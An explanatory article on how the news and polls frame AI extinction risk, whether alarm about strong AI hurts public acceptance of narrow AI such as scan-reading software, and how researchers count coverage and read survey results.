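# Media and public framing of AI risk, and whether alarm about strong AI harms the reception of narrow AI

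## The claim that alarm about strong AI harms narrow AI

Some critics argue that warnings about strong AI turn the public against software that could help them now, by making people afraid of a future machine. These critics often think the warnings are false as well, but that is a separate objection. Such warnings are much older than today's technology, but they moved from fiction to the front pages in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That May, researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

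Strong AI means future AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all mental tasks. It includes artificial general intelligence, which the philosopher Price (2024) defines in *Big bang, low bar* as machines that reach or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks. It also includes artificial superintelligence, a term that Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, reserve for AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence in every respect. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a program that really has a mind, but nobody in this dispute uses it that way. Warnings about strong AI mostly concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

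Narrow AI does one limited job, such as reading scans, forecasting the weather or flagging suspicious card payments. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fall somewhere between narrow and strong AI, since one model does many different jobs. They complicate the claim that alarm about strong AI harms narrow AI, because someone who fears them may be judging a product already on the market.

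Public acceptance matters for narrow AI because much of it works only with other people's consent. For example, software that reads chest X-rays marks whatever looks abnormal, based on patterns learned from earlier images. It helps a patient only if a hospital buys it and a doctor acts on the mark, and a regulator or the patient can still refuse it. The Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of science, contrasted popular stories of humanlike robots with real systems of this kind, which help doctors detect breast cancer or emergency services respond to floods. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favours rapid uptake of AI, argued in a report on a British opinion survey that widespread adoption would require broad public acceptance.

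Both sides also argue about frames. A frame is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and so influences which ones the audience weighs. A news story can present the X-ray software as an aid to radiologists or as their replacement without changing any facts about it.

### Four claims that travel together

Spillover is the claim that alarm about strong AI changes how people see narrow AI. Critics argue that the change is for the worse, because both are called "AI" and fear of one carries over to the other.

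A separate claim is that talk of existential risk makes people care less about AI's present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made this claim in May 2023, when they urged attention to today's problems over "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". Agar and Vilaça explain how this could happen with an idea from the psychologist Elke Weber, that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new worry leaves less for the others. For example, they fear that worry about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, reduces worry about climate change. They point out that a film can make people worry more about a threat without offering any evidence about it, but they leave to conjecture how much of the recent rise in worry comes from films and how much from ChatGPT's real abilities.

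Under complementarity, by contrast, worry about one danger raises worry about others. The term can also mean that remedies for one danger help against another. Brauner and Chan, for example, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for *Time*, that fixing AI's present problems could help prevent extinction threats. That could be true even if the public's worries did compete.

Another claim is that alarm works as advertising because it makes the product look powerful. On this view, a chief executive who worries in public about his company's AI is also telling investors how much it can do.

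A survey experiment could distinguish between these claims. Researchers would randomly assign people to see either a warning that AI may cause human extinction or a neutral message, then ask both groups the same questions.

| Claim | Question to both groups | Expected answers from those who read the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Would you let software help read your scan? | Less willing than the control group |
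| Distraction | How much does biased or intrusive AI worry you now? | Less worried |
| Complementarity | How much does biased or intrusive AI worry you now? | More worried |
| Advertising | How capable are AI products? Would you buy them, or invest? | Capability rated higher, and no less wish to buy or invest |

Distraction and complementarity cannot both hold, on average, for the same people and the same harms. Spillover and distraction can both hold, but it would be odd for readers to grow warier of the scan software while worrying less about the mistakes it might make. Spillover and advertising can both hold only if alarm affects audiences differently, for example by exciting investors and putting patients off.

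In survey experiments, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about existential risk did not lessen concern about present harms. Surveys can test only part of the claim that such warnings are a distraction, because they measure private opinion. People who make this claim are often concerned about newspaper space and legislators' time, which could shift towards extinction even if private opinion stayed the same.

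### Who has argued for spillover, and on what grounds

An early, related argument came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term effects of their work, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the opportunities and challenges of real applications. The panel doubted that AI would run out of control or that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One of its groups suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were and how AI could improve the quality of human life.

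That complaint is closer to distraction than to spillover. Horvitz and Selman called the radical visions frightening, but they never claimed that frightened people reject applications. They were also AI researchers themselves, and Horvitz worked at Microsoft. The panel's confidence did not last. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings of 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he noted, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was starting to work.

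The Asilomar meeting inspired the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a standing project at Stanford. Its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, makes the causal claim outright. The panel of seventeen experts predicted that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", missteps would follow that slowed its development or drove it underground, and that these would impede work on making AI safe and reliable. The summary gives no survey or precedent to support this prediction. It describes harm to research and does not mention, for example, patients refusing scans. Most members of the panel were academics, but others came from Microsoft Research, Rethink Robotics and X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company.

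Public fear looked like a mistake given the panel's view of the technology. Its members found no sign of an imminent threat to humankind and no "general purpose" AI, because each system took years of specialised work on a single task. The second finding no longer holds now that general-purpose models exist. The panel also expected self-driving cars to be most people's first experience of AI in physical form and to strongly influence public opinion of AI. If so, narrow AI can gain or lose public support through its own performance, whatever anyone says about superintelligence.

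*AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords select committee report, found that many researchers and others connected with AI development thought the public was unduly negative about AI and blamed Hollywood and sensationalist reporting. They also considered the attention given to remote threats such as superintelligence a distraction. Some feared that AI would meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops, and some openly said that a backlash could make their own work harder.

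The peers' own account of the crops suggests a different cause. Companies had struggled to explain what individual consumers would gain, and people came to believe that large corporations would take most of the benefit. Consumers often don't see the savings from AI either, so the committee told businesses to pass them on through better and cheaper services. People could reject AI for this reason without hearing any frightening story about it. Other witnesses blamed the developers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič accused scientists of exaggerating AI's potential to win grants, and several people warned against building trust for its own sake when some uses of AI would not deserve it. The committee sided with neither group. It thought the real risks were far more mundane than superintelligence, but it also concluded that government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of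 AI.

In December of that year, the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, explained more fully how fear might do harm. They had gathered more than 150 experts in four workshops. In the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, they warned that false fears could overshadow problems AI was already causing and lead people to pass up highly beneficial technology. Governments might also over-regulate, or waste effort regulating things that needed no rules. They worried that exaggerated hope would damage public confidence too if the bubble burst. They also acknowledged that extreme fear can do good, as some participants thought that fear of nuclear power had helped its engineers build safety into their working culture.

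These sentences are hedged with "may" and "can", and they rest on what experts said to one another in workshops. The organisers themselves asked for more research on how stories about AI affect its reception. They did not sell AI, but they were not neutral about the outcome. The Royal Society's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), presented more varied portrayals as a way "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology".

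According to ITPro's *UK gov says media reports to blame for public distrust of AI*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, found that people thought AI "scary and futuristic" but were comfortable with some of its most basic uses. This seems to be evidence against spillover, since fear of AI in general had not put people off these uses. But 32% were uneasy about AI recommending web pages in search results, a mundane use. A single survey also cannot show that the media caused the distrust, because it has no comparison group that missed the coverage.

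In the United States the complaint became an argument against regulation. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer from the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) described the warnings that followed ChatGPT as a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats, but argue that extremely negative framing can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Such rules could do this harm even if patients' opinions of AI scans did not change.

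Their evidence is headlines, quotations and a count of bills. State legislators had introduced more than 90 AI-related bills by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. The count shows that politicians had noticed AI, but not how many of the bills would have followed ChatGPT's arrival without any talk of extinction. The three also show why the press might favour alarm, citing an editor at the *Guardian* who said that his worst-case article on AI drew five times as many readers as its best-case companion. Barkley and Thierer both work for organisations that argue for light regulation of new technology, Barkley as director of public policy at the Abundance Institute and Thierer as a policy analyst at the R Street Institute.

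The complaint that drew the most notice in 2026 came from Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that power the AI industry. On a podcast in January, TechSpot reported, he said that "very well-respected people" had done "a lot of damage" by painting a "doomer narrative", in which AI ends in catastrophe. He argued that with 90% of the messaging about the end of the world, a figure he probably did not mean literally, people were too scared to invest in making AI safer and more useful. That investment goes largely to general-purpose models, so even if Huang is right, the companies that lose out are not obviously those making narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans.

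Huang also disputes that strong AI is near. In the same conversation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, he put the arrival of a godlike AI on a "biblical or galactic scale". By May he was also arguing that alarm harms graduates. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on the harm of persuading them not to become software engineers when the country might need more of them than ever. He dismissed as "ridiculous" the predictions that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Of these, only the threat to humanity's existence is plainly about strong AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the jobs forecast about the next few years, and he and Huang had already clashed over limits on selling advanced chips to China.

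TechSpot grouped Huang's complaint with those of two Microsoft executives. Satya Nadella wanted the conversation to move beyond "slop", the popular word for poor machine-made content, and Mustafa Suleyman called public criticism of AI "mind-blowing". But people can dismiss current AI products as slop without thinking about extinction. When vendors blame doomers for all hostility to AI, they include hostility that their own products may have caused.

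### What those who warn reply

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As Price recounts, the editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from real issues. They added that fear of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. The industry's predictions contradict both claims. Huang thinks alarm frightens investors away, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expect it to bring strict rules.

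Price responded first in *Nature and the Machines*, a July 2023 draft written with the historian Matthew Connelly (Price and Connelly 2023), and then alone. He has a stake too, as a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He starts from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before it can safely be ignored. In 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests that the probability should be no higher than the serious-accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude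 upper limit. He argues that wrongly dismissing such a danger does far more harm than wrongly heeding it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. He claims that *Nature* could not have been sure enough to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe, not that one will happen.

His reply to the distraction claim is that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that rules for AI will have to deal with both. The same reasoning applies to spillover, because a warning can have harmful side effects and still be correct. If talk of extinction made every patient in the country refuse a computer-read scan, that would be a serious harm, but it would not change the chance of extinction.

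The principle gives a reason to keep studying a danger and to build institutions that can act on it, but much of that work doesn't require a frightened public. Whether to alarm the public, and in what words, is a separate decision that should take side effects into account. If the stakes are as high as Price describes, even a small cut in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh a good deal of lost benefit. But that argument supports alarm only if alarm brings about the cut, which needs evidence just as the claim of spillover to narrow AI does.

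People who warn about strong AI can also point out that AI companies warn about it too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his worst case as "lights out for all of us" and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. That July, OpenAI announced a team to control superintelligence and wrote in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Huang himself complains that the warnings come from chief executives like him. Such statements may be sincere, or they may be salesmanship; as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues put it, "The paranoia is the marketing". Either way, a firm that expected alarm to wreck demand for its own product would have good reason to keep quiet. But this is only weak evidence that alarm doesn't harm narrow AI. OpenAI sells a general-purpose model, so if its warnings put people off AI that reads medical scans, other companies lose the sales.

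### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case for blaming warnings about strong AI runs like this:

1. Warnings about strong AI reach a large share of the public. (Empirical.)
2. They make the people who hear them more afraid of strong AI. (Empirical.)
3. The fear carries over to narrow AI, because people judge the two together. (Empirical.)
4. The lower opinion of narrow AI changes what people do: patients decline it, hospitals do not buy it or legislators restrict it. (Empirical.)
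5. The uses lost in this way would have done more good than harm. (Empirical, together with a judgement about what counts as good.)
6. The loss outweighs whatever the warnings achieve. (Partly empirical, since it depends on how likely catastrophe is and how far warnings reduce it; partly a judgement of value.)
7. So those who warn should stop, or change how they warn. (A conclusion about conduct, which no survey can establish.)

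Step 3 makes this a claim about spillover, and its supporters, from Asilomar to Nvidia, have backed it with forecasts, analogies and the experience of people in the field. The step could fail simply because people who don't think of their scan as "AI" would not extend their fear of AI to it. A 2017 survey for the Royal Society, cited by the House of Lords committee, found that 89% of respondents had heard of at least one of eight uses of machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, but only 9% had heard the term. A poll that finds both fear of AI and reluctance to use it does not establish the step, because a bad experience with a chatbot or distrust of the company that makes it could cause both.

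In the regulatory version of the complaint, frightened legislators write rules broad enough to cover every kind of AI, and a maker of scan software can lose its market even if public opinion of scan software doesn't change. An opinion survey would miss that harm. To find it, someone would have to read the laws, see whether they cover narrow AI, and trace what motivated their sponsors.

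## How to find out how the news portrays AI danger

The case against warnings about strong AI starts with the claim that they reach much of the public. People hear about AI in many places, but the news is the easiest to measure. Researchers do this with content analysis, which uses fixed rules to count what a set of news stories contains. Anyone who looks for frightening headlines will find some, as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues did for their primer on "technopanic", but only a count can show how many calmer headlines ran beside them.

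### Counting by fixed rules

A researcher starts by choosing outlets, dates and search words. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched an online news database for English-language news from around the world, using 41 keywords and covering January 2022 to October 2024. They got more than 1.2 million links and kept the 163,314 from national outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated. Paywalls and dead pages blocked about three quarters of those, so the final 42,853 articles, from 27 countries, probably underrepresent newspapers that charge readers.

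Keyword searches also return many irrelevant articles. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) started with 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and kept 8,924. The others mentioned AI only in passing or were about something else, such as Air India.

The next step is to define the categories precisely enough that two people working separately would sort the same story the same way. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) shows how hard this is. Its "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box" frame covers stories in which AI threatens humanity or "what it means to be human", and the definition adds that such stories exaggerate the danger. A coder, the person who sorts the stories, could not apply this definition without first deciding whether the warnings are true. One of the sample headlines, "The AI arms race is changing everything",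 may have nothing to do with extinction. A better rule would be to mark a story "yes" if anyone in it raises the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, whether or not the journalist agrees.

Two or more people then code the same sample separately. If the category is rare, simple agreement makes them look better than they are. Suppose two coders read 100 articles, each marks eight as warnings of extinction, and they have only five of those in common. They disagree on six articles, so they agree on 94%, which sounds excellent. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck:

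α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Shuffling all their answers at random among the articles would produce disagreement on about 14.8% of the articles. Alpha is therefore 1 − 6/14.8, or about 0.59, well below the 0.80 that researchers usually want. The two coders in the 27-country study reached 0.97 on a sample of 1,060 harms.

With a few hundred articles, people can code every article by hand. For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen trained three graduate students to code 208 American articles for 40 variables. Allaham and his co-authors had far too many articles for that, so they had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, do the coding and compared its answers with their own on the 1,060 harms. Recall is the share of the items in a category that the model finds, and precision is the share of the items it puts there that belong.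 The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as perfect. GPT-4o's F1 score averaged only 0.60 across the categories. It put 14.6% of the harms in plainly wrong categories, and many of its other mistakes were debatable. The researchers kept six categories, including existential risk, in which recall was at least 0.70.

Small errors matter a lot when few stories belong to a category. If 30 of 1,000 articles warn of extinction, software with a recall of 0.70 finds 21 of them. If it also wrongly marks 2% of the other 970, it adds another 19, so nearly half of the 40 articles it marks don't warn of extinction.

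### Five invented headlines

Many studies score a story's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative because software can do this easily. The invented stories below show what such a score leaves out.

| Headline | Picture | Sentiment | Warns about strong AI? | Shows narrow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spots tumours that doctors missed | A breast scan | Positive | No | Yes |
| Hospital drops scan software after false alarms | A hospital ward | Negative | No | Yes |
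| Superintelligence could kill us all, scientists warn | A medical robot delivering pills | Negative | Yes | Only in the picture |
| Chatbot gave patients dangerous advice | A phone | Negative | No | No, a general-purpose model |
| Is AI slipping out of our control? | The Terminator's metal skull | Negative | Coders disagree | Depends on the article |

Sentiment analysis rates 80% of this coverage as negative. Someone could easily report that figure as alarm about strong AI, though only one headline, or two at most, clearly warns about it. A fair complaint about a product's false alarms gets the same score as the superintelligence warning, which associates fear of a future machine with an existing one that delivers pills.

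To find stories that mix strong and narrow AI, a coder has to answer the last two columns separately, using both the words and the picture, and then count the stories with a "yes" in both. Software that reads only text would classify the superintelligence story as strong AI and miss the robot in the picture. The Terminator story could mix the two the other way, with an article about narrow AI, such as a bank's loan software, illustrated by a film about human extinction.

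### Coverage before ChatGPT

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied three decades of *New York Times* coverage of AI. Their 2017 analysis found that interest in AI rose markedly after 2009 and that the coverage was more often positive than negative, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025). *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that fear of losing control of AI grew over the period, but so did hope for its use in healthcare. At least in that newspaper, then, alarm about strong AI did not displace good news about a narrow use.

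Chuan, Tsai and Cho's study of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 also found that coverage discussed benefits more than risks. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analyzed coverage from March to October 2020. A "social progress" frame, in which AI solves problems and improves life, appeared in 55% of it, and a "Pandora's box" frame, in which AI has catastrophic or uncontrollable effects, appeared in 33%. The Pandora's box frame also included job losses and invasions of privacy, so the 33% doesn't measure how often the news discussed extinction.

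Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman sorted news coverage of AI from 2010 to 2021 into 14 frames. According to a summary by Vicsek and colleagues (Nguyen among them), coverage grew more critical and more political over those years, but English-language outlets still wrote more about expected benefits than about risks.

One reason for the favourable tone is that much of the coverage relied on people and companies with a stake in AI. In a 2018 study of British coverage, nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Vicsek and colleagues studied articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. They found that 71% of articles citing only people with a stake in the AI described were mainly favourable, compared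 with 12% of articles citing no such people.

Warnings about strong AI did get into the news in these years, often from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who both spoke out in 2014. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced such warnings from 2014 to 2018 from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with standing in one field who make claims about another, and he found AI experts largely absent from the debate. So a modest number of stories can matter if officials read them. However, we cannot know from a chronology what those documents would have contained without the warnings. The finding that AI experts were largely absent is also dated, because leading AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

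### What changed after ChatGPT

The volume of coverage changed most. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those with at least one AI term and one risk term. Articles with both made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. The rule is loose, since a story could mention AI in one paragraph and a risk in another, but the same rule applied in both years.

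The tone got darker too. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that suggest more emphasis on risk than before, including Roe and Perkins's study of 671 British headlines from 2023. Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety index" for European and American headlines in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) and found more negative feeling after ChatGPT's launch. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study, running to September 2023, which found that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons.

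But the share of AI news that is negative shows very little about AI without a baseline, because a lot of news is grim whatever its subject. Piper and Pearman are unusual in having checked for this. They compared articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024, with articles from the same outlets that had turned up in the search but were mainly about something else. In their model, a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for the others. North American coverage of AI was therefore less negative than the rest of North American news, though much more negative than AI coverage in China, India or the Middle East, where the chance was below 15%. Healthcare stories were among the more positive.

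Although these studies were published as late as 2026, several cover news only up to 2024. Newer figures point to a further decline in the tone of coverage, from a fairly favourable level. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 498 articles about AI in companies by hand and found that 47% were positive and 32% neutral. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covered 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets for CARMA, a firm that sells media measurement to companies. It found that the positive share fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose by 15 percentage points.

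Negative coverage was mostly about harms already under way. Sanchis lists cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and military use, and reports that immediate threats like these replaced the loss of human oversight, which was the dominant worry in 2025. All the counts end before September 2026, when the argument about extinction spread well beyond AI circles, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

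### How much of the coverage is about extinction

The 27-country study gives the most useful estimate. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm from AI, 7.24% raised existential risk, which the coders took to include the end of humanity, loss of control over AI and AI that works against human interests. That is about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles. Half of the 16,312 articles covered economic and political harms, and privacy and discrimination also came up more often than existential risk. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles versus 6.8%.

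Other studies report much higher figures because their categories are much broader. In Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries, 20% of the American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes both stories about AI that might "annihilate" humankind and stories about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about the chatbots, while right-leaning outlets mostly wrote about annihilation.

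| Study | Stories | What the category took in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 in three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Threat to humanity's existence | "A few" articles |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 reporting harms, 2022–24 | Extinction, loss of control, AI working against human interests | 7.24% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | US articles, 2022–24 | Extinction and ordinary failures of AI systems | 20.0% |
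| Brewer and colleagues | AI coverage, March–October 2020 | Any catastrophic or uncontrollable effect, including job losses | 33% |

Only the first two rows concern warnings about strong AI, and they suggest that such warnings were a small part of AI news up to late 2024. Newer data offer some support for this. Shen used software to group the *Journal*'s risk articles into recurring topics and matched these to seven kinds of risk, but got no usable measure for safety and system failure, the kind that includes extinction. "AI as an existential threat" was one of the narratives Sanchis tracked in the first half of 2026, but it was not among the top four.

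Counting articles doesn't measure how much attention they get, though. The *Guardian* editor's worst-case article drew five times as many readers as its companion. If every extinction story outdrew other AI stories by that much, the 2.8% of articles about extinction would account for about an eighth of the reading. One editor's anecdote is weak evidence for that multiplier, but the calculation shows why both Huang's complaint that alarm dominates the conversation and a count that finds little alarm could seem right to honest people.

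None of these studies counted how often stories blur strong and narrow AI. This is a serious gap, because such stories are the most likely way for fear of strong AI to spread to narrow AI. The closest count is of a different confusion, in which journalists describe today's chatbots as if they had minds. According to notes on *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which covers 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, such descriptions were present but not dominant, and varied more by outlet than by region.

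Category labels can also mislead. Shen's "Misinformation" measure peaked mainly on news about AI laws and voluntary safety commitments, so it is worth reading a few of the articles behind any number.

### Film robots and missing stories

Most counts of news coverage leave out pictures. Both of Allaham's studies used programs that collected only the text of articles, and Shen analysed titles and main text. These figures therefore don't show how often a story about fraud detection runs with a picture of the Terminator.

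Films supply images of both menacing and friendly AI. Brewer and colleagues trace the menacing kind from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), to Skynet, and list friendly machines such as Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films. Earlier writers had the impression that the villains overshadow the helpers, but they had not counted them systematically. Bingaman's experiment, which paired some texts about AI with menacing film images, is better evidence of the effects of such images than any impression of how common they are.

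*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, who tended to think that the public hears the wrong stories about AI. The scholars said that these stories present AI as either a cure for everything or a menace, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. They thought there were too few stories about ordinary uses, such as cleaning, care for the elderly or tracking bird migration. One scholar pointed out that the same technique can detect movement in a drone's video and help to read hospital scans, which is hard to fit into a story about good or evil machines.

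The three researchers say they recorded what experts believe about AI stories and did not study the stories themselves. Vicsek and colleagues studied AI stories in three elite newspapers a year or two later and found much that the experts had missed. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present. The most common complaint was that AI did not work well enough, and the words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared. The experts may still have been right about films, advertising or the tabloids, but these findings are a reason not to rely on specialists' impressions of what "the media" say. The House of Lords committee heard this sort of evidence from AI researchers.

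### Media use and opinion

Even a perfect count of news coverage would not show how the coverage affects people, so researchers usually go on to ask people what they read and think. Brewer and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans more than once. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI in terms of social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. Because coverage leaned favourable, the researchers expected these people to become more supportive of AI over time, and following technology news did predict change in support. The link between watching science fiction and change in support depended on people's other habits, including how closely they followed the news.

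Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying them once because it shows whether the news habit came before the change of opinion, but it doesn't show that the habit caused the change. Someone who enjoys new gadgets will read about them and may also warm to AI from using it more. A programmer might follow the news because of a job that is also changing her opinion of AI.

Comparisons between newspapers have a similar weakness. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that European survey data link differences in coverage to differences in public opinion. But people choose newspapers that suit their views, and editors know who their readers are, so opinion may shape coverage at least as much as coverage shapes opinion.

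News coverage and public trust don't always move together. In Sanchis's surveys, trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026 while the coverage turned more negative. She suggests that everyday use now matters more to trust than headlines do. That is plausible, but two percentages can't establish it, and trust might have risen faster with more favorable coverage. Separating the effect of the news from other influences takes a survey experiment.

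These studies also measure opinion too broadly. Brewer and colleagues tracked support for AI in general. Over the same months, a person could have grown warier of superintelligence and keener on software that reads medical scans, and a single score for "AI" would not show either change.

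## How to read a poll about AI danger

In 2026 pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share who thought so ranged from 17% to 73%, depending on the question and which answers one counts. Both figures come from September, and most of the difference comes from wording and counting rather than a change in opinion, so people on either side of the spillover argument can find a number that suits them. Before relying on one, it helps to check who answered, what the pollster asked, which answers people could choose, whether the question defined "AI", and whether it was about AI in general or one use of it.

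### Who answered, and when

NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters around the start of March. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June poll of 3,488 adults, including people who never vote. Either group is a sensible choice, but the results may differ only because NBC limited its poll to registered voters and Pew did not.

A poll's results also depend on how the pollster found these people. Pew recruits its panel at random, so in principle almost any adult in the country could be chosen. Many cheaper online polls rely on volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more and others less, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody measured, and people who like filling in surveys on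 a screen may well be more at ease with AI than other people are.

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a share p among n people, at the usual 95% level, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,000 people and an even split, this comes to 3.1 points, the margin NBC reports. But weighting makes the real margin larger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the margin by the square root of a "design effect", which was 1.67 in its summer survey. The margin for its 1,320 people is therefore 3.5 points, wider than NBC's despite the larger sample.

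Small changes between polls may be due to chance. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

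The date matters as well. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Answers given in such a week are partly a reaction to the news, and one poll cannot show how long that reaction lasts.

### The question and the answers on offer

Two Ipsos polls taken about a month apart show how much the answer options can affect the results. In the Reuters poll, 39% called AI's effect on society negative, 11% called it positive, and about half were unsure or gave no answer. In October Ipsos polled for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so almost everyone picked a side. The favourable share was probably higher because the second question pushed undecided people to choose, not because nearly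 four times as many people had come to like AI.

Pollsters differ in how they handle people who don't know. According to the notes to Pew Research Center's February survey (2026), "no answer" normally includes people on the telephone who say they don't know how to answer. When a question offers "not sure" as a choice, Pew counts those people there instead, and "no answer" covers only refusals and skipped questions. Offering such an option can change the results a great deal. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether the people leading AI development represent the public's interests, 5% said yes, 37% said no and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. Without the last option, the poll might have shown a large majority saying no.

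NBC's poll asked the same group of voters two questions about AI. When asked to rate their feelings towards it, 26% were positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. When asked whether its benefits outweigh its risks or the reverse, 57% chose the risks and 34% the benefits. The second question offered no neutral answer, and only 2% volunteered "a little of both". It also asked for a judgement rather than a feeling, so the missing middle option may not explain the whole difference. Neither question mentioned strong AI, and a voter who chose "risks" may have been thinking of job losses.

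Questions that ask people to agree or disagree are easy to misuse, because many people agree with whatever sounds reasonable. In a poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) tested five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them. For example, 83% agreed with the pope's remark that AI does not know what love or friendship means, and 61% agreed with his remark that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationships. Someone who published only one of these results could describe the public as hostile to AI or as open to it.

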